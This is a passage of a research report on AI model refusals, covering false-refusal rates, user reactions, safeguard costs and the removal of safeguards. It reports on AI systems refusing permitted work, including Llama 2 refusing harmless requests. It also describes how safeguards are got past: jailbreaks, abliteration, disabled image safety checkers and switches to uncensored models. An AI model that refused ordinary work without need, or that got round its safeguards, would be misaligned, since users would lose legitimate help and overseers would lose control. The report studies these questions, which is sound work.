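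In this case, outside pressure increased false refusals, even though the company knew how they would hinder its users. Moussouris also points out that attackers can use open-weight and foreign models instead, and so can a blocked defender. Neither she nor the open letter reports that anyone moved to an uncensored model because of Fable 5.

### Fiction and politics

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tested models on text that hardly anyone would call harmful. Every two weeks during the summer of 2025, they asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and a DeepSeek model to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, and the DeepSeek model's rate was in between.

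GPT-4.1 gave the page's length as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, although it had repeated longer pages hundreds of times. If those refusals had nothing to do with the content and are excluded, GPT-4.1's refusal rate would be about the same as GPT-5's.

Dai and colleagues also ran the pages through a filter that OpenAI offers to developers. It flagged 2.4% of them, mostly for violence. The flagged pages included descriptions of television police dramas and a page about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. A crime novelist could reasonably expect such a filter to flag their work. But the test used descriptions of existing stories, so it doesn't show how often a model refuses to write a new one. There is much less evidence on fiction than on biology.

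Although average refusal rates were low, rates on some subjects were high. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on topics sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Some rates changed suddenly. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse two pages about abortion, the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills.

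Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to political events, but say this is speculation. Each jump involves only a handful of pages, and chance plays a part. When they ran several abortion pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each, it refused one of them 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular tests. It refused another page all 100 times, and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. The refusals were real, but one run every two weeks is too few to tell reliably when they began.

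Models refuse much more often when asked to write political criticism themselves. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models with requests for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions. The requests covered five places that actively punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second.

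The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, where the criticism would be legal, and switched off the cloud companies' filters. They repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 replies, including replies to other questions about opinions and violence. They could ask for the same flyer about two governments and see whether the answer changed, so nobody had to decide which requests were harmless.

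Refusal rates varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and poem. GPT-5.2 refused almost equally often for permissive and restrictive places (23% and 24%). Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests for permissive places and 59% for restrictive ones, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% and 30%. A user who wants a flyer about the Thai king could therefore switch to another mainstream model and wouldn't need an uncensored one.

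The study can't show why the models behave this way. They may have learned the restrictions from their training data, or their developers may have wanted to protect protesters, since a flyer can get somebody arrested in Bangkok. The models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for poems, which fits the second explanation. When the researchers asked for opinions instead, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries.

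Models' explanations for their refusals don't reliably show why they refused. Some refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, but the same models then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles.

### Do the most restrictive models have the most uncensored copies?

If false refusals lead people to remove safeguards, then among equally popular models, those that refuse the most harmless requests should have the most uncensored copies. The little evidence available suggests that a model's popularity affects the number of copies more than its false refusals do.

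Several of the models in RefusalBench have public weights. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the benign biology requests, GLM-5 refused 0.4% and DeepSeek V3.2 refused none. Yet the start-up Abliteration built its products on later models from the makers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek. GLM-5 refused 73% of the openly harmful requests, so people who want an altered GLM may mostly want answers to disputed or harmful requests. However, biology is only one subject, and the later models may refuse harmless requests more often.

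The people who make uncensored models also seem to follow new releases. The account that ran Heretic on 72 base models is very unlikely to have chosen each one because it was strict. Sokhansanj's explanation for the 2025 slowdown, a shortage of notable new models, also supports this view.

Raw counts of uncensored copies can't show whether refusing harmless requests leads people to remove a model's safeguards. In an invented example, one model refuses 2% of harmless requests and has 10 million downloads and 500 uncensored copies, while another refuses 20% and has 1 million downloads and 100 copies. The second model has a fifth as many copies but twice as many per download. A fair test would compare models of similar size and popularity, because people will make few copies of a model that is too large for a home computer, however often it refuses.

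Even that test would miss people who give up on a private model. Only Anthropic can alter Claude's weights, so a security tester whom Fable 5 keeps blocking has to download an altered version of another model, perhaps one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Any count by base model would then record this as a removal of Qwen's safeguards, although Anthropic's filter caused it.

Researchers could get closer to the cause by comparing downloads before and after companies change their safeguards. For example, Fable 5's stricter coding filter arrived on 1 July 2026. If false refusals lead people to remove safeguards, downloads of uncensored coding models should have risen more in the following weeks than downloads of the ordinary models they came from.

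## How people react when a model refuses

Researchers have studied reactions to refusals by asking people to rate them, counting votes between rival answers, and reading what users typed next. This evidence is more direct than download counts, which don't show what someone did after a particular refusal. People clearly dislike refusals, but how much depends greatly on the wording. In chat logs, most users stopped writing in the conversation after a refusal, and most of the others asked again. None of the studies tracked whether users then turned to an uncensored model.

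### Five replies to the same question

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot replies each, 3,840 in total. For each question, participants had to imagine having a particular motive. One question was how companies usually prevent network intrusions. Its wording was the same in both versions, but in one the participant imagined being an IT specialist protecting a company, and in the other a hacker who wanted to get past its defences.

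The chatbot gave one of five kinds of reply:

- A flat refusal declined and gave no reason.
- An explained refusal declined and gave one.
- A redirection declined but offered information on a safer, related topic.
- Partial compliance gave general information without the specifics that would let someone act on it.
- Full compliance answered the question.

Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial compliance also lowered their ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again, but by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between. The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings. The best predictor was whether the reply matched the participant's expectations. An earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues (2024), which *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises, also found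 that brief denials frustrated people more than informative or redirecting ones.

Partial compliance may have done well partly because people didn't notice it. Zheng and colleagues defined it as a vague or incomplete reply with no mention of its limits, and they call the effect an "illusion of compliance". The participants had no task to finish, so a vague answer caused them no trouble. An IT specialist with a real network to secure would soon find the gaps, and might be angrier than after an honest refusal. The experiment didn't test partial answers that included a clear statement of what was left out.

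Zheng and colleagues put similar questions to nine models and found that they rarely chose partial compliance on their own, and did so less often than they gave other kinds of refusal. They also tested six models of the kind developers use to score replies during training, and these often ranked partial compliance last. Developers can train models to give safe partial answers, but in 2025 the usual scoring apparently discouraged them.

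### Explanations and repeated refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how people react to repeated refusals, which a single reply can't show. Each of the 599 participants worked through 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. Half of the answers they saw were true and half were false. The system refused zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Some groups also got a short reason with each refusal.

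The system refused because it supposedly lacked relevant information or had found conflicting information, not for safety reasons. Users may forgive a model more readily for not knowing something than for withholding it, so the results may not carry over to safety refusals.

On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2, whether there were two refusals or four. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.91 when there were two refusals but only to 1.41 when there were four, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. Even with only two refusals, both explained, average satisfaction across all 18 replies was slightly lower than for the system that never refused (3.21 compared with 3.38).

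Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The reported averages imply that the false answers scored about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, so participants thought they might well be right. An answer that may be right is better than none when a mistake does no harm, as in this study, but the risk would be too great for someone asking about a drug dose.

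The compliance budget theory predicts that each further refusal should be harder to bear, and this experiment gives it mixed support. Explained refusals got lower ratings when there were more of them. Unexplained refusals didn't, but their average rating was 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1, so it had little room to fall. Participants' overall opinion of the system was about the same in every group, which suggests that people can resent a refusal without turning against the product. However, people with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. Four refusals may also be too few to wear out participants' patience, especially when they are being paid for their time.

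### Which refusals people vote against

On the website Chatbot Arena, users type their own prompts, read replies from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch sorted 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a program that classified the rest. The program was right 88% of the time on replies it had not seen.

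The classification separates ethical refusals from technical ones. A refusal is ethical when the model declines a request as unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, and technical when it declines because it can't do the task, such as looking up today's gold price. Some replies include a disclaimer but still attempt the task.

| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
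| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Judging by win rates, users penalised ethical refusals about twice as heavily as technical ones. Pasch thinks people may find ethical refusals patronising, because the model seems to be judging the user's intentions. Reactance would also predict the heavier penalty. But the two kinds of refusal respond to different requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reason for refusing. For example, if one model declines to give today's gold price and the other gives a number, a user who realises the number may be invented could sensibly vote for the refusal.

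People evidently object far more to getting no answer than to reading a disclaimer. Responses that mentioned ethical concerns but still attempted the task won 27% of their comparisons with ordinary answers, while ethical refusals won 4%.

Pasch also ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation filter to see whether people accept refusals more readily on sensitive subjects. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% on prompts that the filter flagged. On the other prompts, they won 7% of the time and lost 55%. This suggests that people find some refusals more justified than others, but the rival model was probably also more likely to refuse flagged prompts. Two refusals would often tie, which may explain part of the difference.

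The filter did not flag 70% of the refused prompts. These included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, where a refusal may well be mistaken or disputed. Refusals to help with illegal activity won 15% of the time, while refusals of violent prompts won only 5% of the time, no more often than refusals of unflagged prompts. The filter's violence category can include fiction, so many of the users who sent violent prompts may have wanted a story.

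Chatbot Arena attracts people who enjoy testing models, and some of them will have typed a risky prompt just to see which model would answer. Voting against a refusal also takes less effort than cancelling a subscription or downloading a model.

### Moving to a more permissive model

Votes can still help predict which models people would use if they could choose freely. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used data from the same website, now called LMArena, to build a discrete choice model, which estimates from people's choices how much they value each feature of a product. Here the features were the quality of an AI model's answers and the chance that it would refuse. The method also accounted for users' choice between sending a safe prompt and a risky one.

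Proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but they also refused more often. Open models usually lose on safe prompts, where they have to compete on quality, but if a proprietary model refuses a risky prompt, a mediocre answer from an open model is the best one available. Strict rules at the leading companies therefore leave part of the market to weaker open models.

Making every model refuse the same prompts could therefore help the largest companies. Open models would lose the one advantage they have with these users, and the market could become more concentrated. Kireyev and Vitorino treat this as a trade-off between competition and safety. Their result gives some support to people who worry about a few companies setting the limits, although it concerns market share rather than freedom of speech.

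The open models in such comparisons are mostly ordinary ones that still refuse many requests, so the study is about switching to a less strict provider rather than removing a safeguard. Uniform rules would prevent this switching, but they would not stop someone from altering a model at home. Some users who now settle for a slightly more permissive model might therefore turn to an uncensored one. Votes between ordinary models can't show how many would.

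### What users type next

Logs of real conversations show what people did after a refusal, but don't by themselves show whether the refusal caused it. People who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever the model replies, so simply comparing conversations with and without refusals overstates how often refusals make people leave. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) addresses this by using the randomness in how chatbots choose their words, which means a model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. In one example, the same request for a violent gangster's speech appears in two conversations, and the user left after the model refused but continued when it answered.

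Kireyev applied this method to 15 models, using public logs from 2023 to 2025 and only prompts that a moderation filter rated as at least slightly risky. The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and log. In seven of these, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again. The other six showed no clear effect. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the estimates imply that about 14% of users wrote again after a refusal, and that about 27% would have if the model had answered.

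Correcting for risky prompts can greatly reduce the measured effect of a refusal. Users of Koala, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to about 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts. The result for GPT-4.1 mini, one of the six without a clear effect, is weak evidence about refusals. Fewer than 3% of users continued with it even when it answered, so a refusal could not lower that rate by much.

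Short refusals seemed to drive away more people than long ones. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the drop was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones, though the margins of error overlap. Pasch likewise found that longer ethical refusals won more votes. These results count slightly against the prediction from reactance that a lecture makes things worse, since a lecture makes a refusal longer. But a long refusal may also contain an apology, a reason or a useful alternative, and neither study separated these.

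Across all 13 combinations, users wrote again in the same conversation after about 14% of refusals. Of those who did, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, 20% tried a jailbreak or otherwise put pressure on the model, 10% changed the subject, and 8% complained. By this count, an attempt to get round the safeguard directly followed only about 2% of refusals.

That figure underestimates how many people persist, because users often start again in a new conversation. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied people who used a chatbot to write stories and linked their prompts by similar wording. The prompts came from WildChat, one of the two logs that Kireyev used. When someone revised an earlier prompt, the earlier version was in a different conversation 94% of the time. Many of the people who seem to give up in Kireyev's data may have soon tried again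 in a new conversation.

Among prompts on sensitive subjects, 17% of those sent after a refusal repeated the previous prompt, compared with 8% of those sent after an answer. Some of the repeats after a refusal got an answer. A user whose second attempt works has lost a few seconds and has little reason to look for another model.

Deshmukh and colleagues also found that when a series of related story prompts contained a jailbreak, the first one was in the opening prompt 83% of the time. They conclude that people usually plan a jailbreak in advance instead of resorting to one after a refusal. Refusals could still be the underlying cause, since these users may have learned from earlier stories or from other people to expect them. But looking for jailbreaks only in the minutes after a refusal will miss most of them.

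Refusals don't fully explain why users kept revising sexually explicit stories. Many continued because they wanted more of the same. The chatbot refused about 23% of sexually explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the others, and users revised explicit stories more times. But when Deshmukh and colleagues looked only at series with no refusals, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as long as other stories by the same users.

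People react similarly when a model refuses because it can't do the task. In the student logs described in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), some undergraduates responded to such refusals by rewriting their request. One student, who wanted ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book that it couldn't see, replied with a one-word insult and left.

WildChat and the other log come from free research websites, whose users tend to be enthusiasts and testers. Some may have chosen such a site to avoid sending their prompts from their own account. A company's paying customers could behave quite differently.

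### From dislike to removal

A low rating of a refusal is weak evidence that somebody will remove the safeguard. The rating partly reflects how much the interruption bothered the user, and perhaps how useful the missing answer would have been. It doesn't reflect how hard the safeguard is to remove or how much harm the user expects after removing it.

Satisfaction surveys can be misleading about who has the most reason to set up an uncensored model. Suppose a student gives a refusal the lowest possible score, then rephrases the question and gets an answer ten seconds later. A security tester finds each refusal only mildly irritating but gets twenty a day, and each one stops a job. The student is angrier, but the tester has much more reason to set up an uncensored model.

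The experiments also leave out the conditions that make removal attractive or difficult. Participants couldn't install another model, look for a jailbreak or ask a follow-up question. They had no work that depended on the answer, and the session ended after a few minutes. If people decide to remove safeguards after weeks of small annoyances, experiments this short can't detect that decision.

Some evidence suggests that people abandon a chatbot after only a few failures. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot by Li and colleagues, in which about 45% of lasting departures followed a single failure to make progress and 90% followed three or fewer. That would suggest that few users leave because their patience slowly runs out. But a bank's customers can telephone the bank, and the failures were mostly misunderstandings rather than refusals. Someone who relies on a general chatbot for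 many tasks may tolerate far more failures before leaving.

Tracking what people do after they leave a product is difficult. A provider can see that a customer stopped paying after several refusals, but not whether the customer went to a competitor, downloaded an altered model or lost interest. Hugging Face can count the download but can't see what happened before it. Linking the refusals to the download would require volunteers who agreed to share their activity across several services, and people with something to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

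### Why satisfaction can't decide what to refuse

The participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred a full answer even when imagining a malicious motive. This may be weak evidence about real criminals, because the participants were playing a role and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in it. The questions were neutral and the researchers had screened every answer for harmful content, so the participants weren't endorsing real help with a crime. They most disliked being surprised, and someone who asks an innocent-sounding question about network security will probably be surprised by a refusal, whatever they intend.

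Still, real criminals probably feel the same way. A fraudster who asks for a phishing script will be happier to get it than to be refused, but the people who would receive the phishing emails don't rate the reply. Satisfaction ratings therefore leave out the harm to other people, as does each user's private calculation about removing safeguards. A company that refused only when users approved would have to help almost everyone.

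Ratings are also an imperfect guide to what is good for users. Nahar and colleagues warn that dissatisfaction alone does not justify relaxing a refusal policy, since their participants preferred false answers to none. People's views may also change with time, and a rating collected seconds after a refusal would miss any such change. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a survey of 53 users and mental health professionals about refusals in emotional support conversations, respondents rated the long-term psychological effects more favourably than the short-term ones. Only 13 of the users had experienced such a refusal, so this is a hint at most.

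User satisfaction can help a provider choose between replies that withhold the same dangerous details. If a flat refusal and an explained one are equally safe, the provider has good reason to use the one that annoys people less. Satisfaction is much less useful for deciding which requests to refuse. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who imagined having a malicious motive reacted worse to a refusal than people who imagined a benign motive. A company that tried to please its most dissatisfied users could therefore end up relaxing justified refusals.

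## Speed, cost and stripped system prompts

Safeguards take computing power to run, which adds cost and delay even if they never refuse anything. Developers could therefore have a reason to remove safety instructions and filters that make no mistakes. In the two best-documented cases, Meta's Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, people mostly complained about false positives. Speed and cost were minor concerns, except for people with small graphics cards.

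### Where the overhead comes from

Safety instructions in a system prompt add input tokens to every request. A filter adds a second model, which has to read the request, the reply or both. If the filter can only judge a complete reply, the user sees nothing until the model has finished writing. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token reply would take ten seconds to appear, whereas most chatbots show the first words almost immediately.

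Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant. Each request contains 1,000 tokens and each reply 500, and the provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Without safeguards, a request costs 1.05 cents. Adding 500 tokens of safety instructions costs another 0.15 cents. A small filter model that reads the request and the reply adds 0.03 cents if it costs $0.20 per million tokens, the input price that 10a Labs reported for Venice's general uncensored model. The total comes to 1.23 cents, an increase of 17%, or $1,800 over a million requests. (Apart from Venice's, the prices are invented, and real ones vary widely.)

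Many providers charge less for text that a developer sends repeatedly. If they charge a tenth of the normal price for the safety instructions, the two safeguards together add only about 4% to the cost.

The overhead matters much more when requests are short. A program that labels customer messages as praise or complaints might send 100 tokens and get back five. Each request costs less than 0.04 cents, and the same two safeguards at full price would make it about five times as expensive. The developer has a good reason to cut the safety instructions and probably loses little protection, since a one-word label can hardly be dangerous.

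Developers can save money this way only on safeguards they control. If a provider requires a filter, developers may pay for it through higher prices.

### What Anthropic's filters add

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One filter checked the user's input and another checked the model's output. The output filter updated its score with every token, so users could read the reply as the model wrote it, and the system cut the reply off if the score rose too high.

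The version meant for everyday use added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals is uncertain because it amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers*, the increase was not statistically significant.

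*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor that needs far less computing. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces as it writes. The researchers estimate that on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate filter model. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a larger filter examines the request and the reply together. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger filter.

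The researchers tested two intermediate designs on the way:

| System | Computing, compared with the older design | Requests refused | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (separate input and output filters) | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both sides | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

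If the older design added 23.7%, then 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The cheapest system also resisted attacks best, so providers don't always have to choose between low cost and protection. But the last column is based on very few cases. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in the older design and two, five and one in the others, so chance could explain the differences among those three.

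Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 and reports a drop of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design themselves, it refused 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final system.

All these figures come from the company that sells the model. The overhead figures measure computing, not how many seconds a user waits.

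### Meta drops its own safety prompt

Llama 2 came with a default system prompt when Meta released it in July 2023. The user mike-ravkine posted the text, about 80 words long, on Hugging Face in *Chat prompt format?*. The prompt told the model to be helpful "while being safe", to avoid anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal, and to explain itself when a question made no sense. The same user complained that the model would "take any excuse it can find to refuse".

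Meta reported a false refusal rate of 0.05%. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary on the release, called that figure very clearly false. Both could have been describing what they saw, since a model can answer nearly all ordinary questions and still refuse many that contain an alarming word.

Meta then stopped using the prompt by default. In its notice, a copy of which is on the Chinese code-sharing platform OpenI, Meta says it acted on community feedback and wanted to reduce false refusals. Meta gives "overly broad instructions to be cautious" as an example of what causes them, and doesn't mention speed or cost. Deleting the 80 words would have saved a developer only about $330 per million requests, at the price used above of $3 per million tokens.

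*XSTest*, the benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, shows the effect of the change. Its creators had criticised the prompt in an early draft, and say Meta removed it in response to this and other criticism. They tested the largest Llama 2 chat model with and without the prompt, and also tested a model from the French company Mistral AI that normally has no safety prompt. Three of them classified the replies by hand.

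| Model | Harmless requests fully refused | Harmless requests partly refused | Unsafe requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with safety prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral with safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Mistral without it | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |

Removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals of harmless requests from 95 to 35 out of 250. With the prompt, the model fully refused 24 of 25 questions about violence in a harmless setting, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Without it, the model explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but still refused, on ethical grounds, to help a user beat their partner at checkers.

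Meta gave up very little protection in return, at least on this test. Neither version of Llama 2 fully answered any of the 200 unsafe requests, and partial refusals rose only from one to five. But the requests were single, direct questions, so the results don't show whether the prompt helped against jailbreaks or in long conversations.

The same decision would have been much worse for Mistral, whose model fully answered 64% of the unsafe requests without a safety prompt and 3.5% with one. Llama 2 had already learned to refuse in training, so the prompt mainly made it more cautious. Mistral's model depended on the prompt for most of its protection. Developers therefore can't tell how much protection they lose by deleting safety instructions unless they test the model without those instructions.

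In its notice, Meta still told developers to keep using a filter to catch unsafe content. By the time it released Llama 4, the company had reversed the purpose of its system prompts. *Suggested System Prompt*, a copy of its advice for that model, recommends one to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, generates images from text, and people can run it on their own computers. It came with a safety checker that blacks out finished images if they seem sexually explicit. Many people disabled the checker. Their reasons are easier to find than most because they explained the problem when they asked for help or posted a fix.

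Krebzonide wrote in *Safety checker is way too sensitive* that the checker on a Hugging Face image generator kept blocking harmless pictures. Krebzonide made a copy of the generator without the checker and found that the blocked images were nearly identical to one the checker had allowed. In *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a forum user asked for a toy cat flying a plane and disabled the checker after it flagged one of the images. Rob2 complained in *Error* of getting only black images even on the default settings, and somebody suggested running a copy without the checker.

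Researchers and companies both complained about false positives. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) cites the checker's high false positive rate as the reason for not using it in a study of inappropriate images. Replicate's *Safety checking* says that the company, which hosts image models, keeps a checker on for people using its website but lets developers switch it off through the API because it sometimes flags safe images.

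None of these sources gives a reliable false positive rate. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports that the checker blacked out 4,620 images, or 1.76% of a large collection. That figure includes both correct blocks and mistakes, such as images for the term "System Clock". The study found that the checker let some sexual images through, and cites earlier work showing that it did not block violence and gore. Users could reasonably conclude that losing images to the checker gained them little protection.

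InvokeAI's *NSFW Checker*, a 2022 help page for a popular program that runs Stable Diffusion, says that the checker added about a second per image, which was generally not noticeable. Memory was a bigger problem. The checker needed 1.2 GB of graphics memory on top of the model's 3.4 GB, so it wouldn't run on cards with less than 6 GB, and it limited the size of the images a user could make. Someone with a 4 GB card might have had to disable the checker to use the program at all, even if the checker had never made a mistake.

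The checker's delay may well have wasted more time than the black images did. If an image takes ten seconds to make and a user retries the 1.76% that the checker blocks, the retries add less than 0.2 seconds per image on average, while the checker adds a full second to every image. Yet the complaints are about the black images. An extra second is easier to overlook than a black square where a toy cat should be, and a second attempt may also fail.

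Some users wanted a milder change than removal. Lightrun's *Allow safety checker pipeline configuration that returns boolean array* reproduces a request to the developers of Diffusers, the Hugging Face library that many people used to run the model. The writer wanted an option for the checker to flag possibly explicit images without blacking them out, though blacking out would remain the default. An app could then blur the image or ask the user before showing it.

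The library's developers instead made the checker easier to switch off. *Lesson 9 official topic*, a forum post announcing the change, says the option is only for experiments and research, and warns against using it in anything open to the public. *SDXL Safety Checker*, a discussion about a later version of the model, says that version's software left the checker out and explains how to add the old one back. *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* explains how to do this for another version. So some developers did extra work to add a safeguard that others were removing, probably because their own products were open to the public.

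The people who ran the generator that Krebzonide had copied kept their checker on. They had found that without it, the model sometimes made explicit images, and they didn't want people to misuse a public page. They were responsible for what strangers did there, while Krebzonide only wanted some harmless pictures.

### Web apps and APIs

Replicate openly applies stricter rules on its website than through its API. OpenAI and Google may do something similar with ChatGPT and Gemini. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 statements on sensitive subjects to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, once through the web app and once through the API (*Dual Standards*, 2026). They judged which reply in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or more heavily hedged.

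All three judges found that the web app was more often the stricter one, but they disagreed widely about how often:

| Judge | Gemini: web app stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: web app stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

The human raters, two of the researchers, saw hardly any difference. They agreed with Claude Haiku's judgements on only 14% of the statements for ChatGPT. A fourth method, a program trained to recognise moderated replies, showed the web app to be much stricter for ChatGPT (86% of replies moderated, compared with 26%) but less strict for Gemini (78% compared with 89%).

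There is probably a difference for ChatGPT, but its size is very uncertain. The two routes also differed in where the researchers put their short instruction to the model, which went into the system prompt on the API but into the user's message on the web. ChatGPT's web replies were about twice as long as its API replies, which gives a model more room for caveats. Lipphardt and colleagues included no harmless statements for comparison, so the study can't show whether false refusals differ.

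If the difference is real, some people can get fewer restrictions by paying for API access, without removing any safeguards. The researchers object that this favours people with money and technical skill. Providers could answer that developers take responsibility for their own users, much as Replicate's customers do when they switch off the image checker. But Lipphardt and colleagues say neither company discloses the difference, so users of the web app don't know they have this choice.

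### Lost capability

Some people believe that safety training makes models less intelligent, so an uncensored model will be better at everything. The first claim has some support. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) took models that had already been trained to reason through hard problems and trained them to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but did worse on reasoning tests. Their scores fell more when the training examples were short, direct refusals than when the examples included reasoning about the request.

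The loss doesn't seem inevitable. In *STAR-1*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on 1,000 carefully chosen safety examples. Safety scores rose by an average of 40%, while reasoning scores fell by only 1.1%. Both papers added safety training to finished open-weight models, so they show little about large companies that combine safety with the rest of a model's training.

Even where safety training lowers a model's scores, suppressing its refusals afterwards may not restore them. There is no particular reason to expect abliteration to restore mathematical skill, for example. Arditi and colleagues found little change on most standard tests, but the altered models did consistently worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose popular answers are wrong.

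A newer model shows the same pattern. One abliterated copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, with about 216,000 downloads, scores 83.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 84.4% for the original. That gap could be due to chance. On the two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, the altered copy scores about six and seven points lower. One of the questions is whether juice fasts can detoxify the body. Someone who switches to an altered model for franker medical information may therefore get answers slightly more likely to repeat a myth.

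These tests contain few requests that a model would refuse, so they don't measure the main benefit of removing safeguards for people whose work the safeguards block. A biologist may reasonably prefer an altered model that is slightly less truthful to one that won't design an enzyme.

Jailbreaks can damage quality far more than abliteration does. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two jailbreaks that broke up the request and disguised the reply. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. So someone who needs correct answers to hard technical questions has a reason to prefer an altered model to an elaborate jailbreak, even though the model they start from may be weaker.

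### Comparing the overhead with refusals

For a person at work, even rare false refusals can cost more than the computing for the filter. At the customer-service prices used earlier, a request costs 1.05 cents. If each false refusal wastes three minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour, it costs $1.50. This comparison assumes that the provider passes on the full cost of its filter and that every extra refusal is a mistake.

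| Filter | Computing per request | Lost working time per request |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (23.7% more computing, 0.38% refused) | 0.25 cents | 0.57 cents |
| 2026 (about 1% more computing, 0.05% refused) | 0.01 cents | 0.075 cents |

Refusals cost this employer about twice as much as computing does with the first filter and about seven times as much with the second, although both amounts are now tiny. A security tester who was wrongly refused on 5% of requests would lose 7.5 cents of working time per request, far more than any filter adds to the bill.

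Cost is a better explanation than speed when nobody is waiting for the answer. A company that labels ten million short messages a month could save a lot of money by cutting its system prompt, and may hardly notice a few refusals. It would have the same reason to cut instructions about tone or formatting, so its motive has little to do with safety.

Saving money also doesn't explain why people choose uncensored models. Someone who runs a model at home avoids a provider's fees whether or not the model refuses requests. The developers who build applications on Dolphin could have saved just as much with an ordinary open-weight model.

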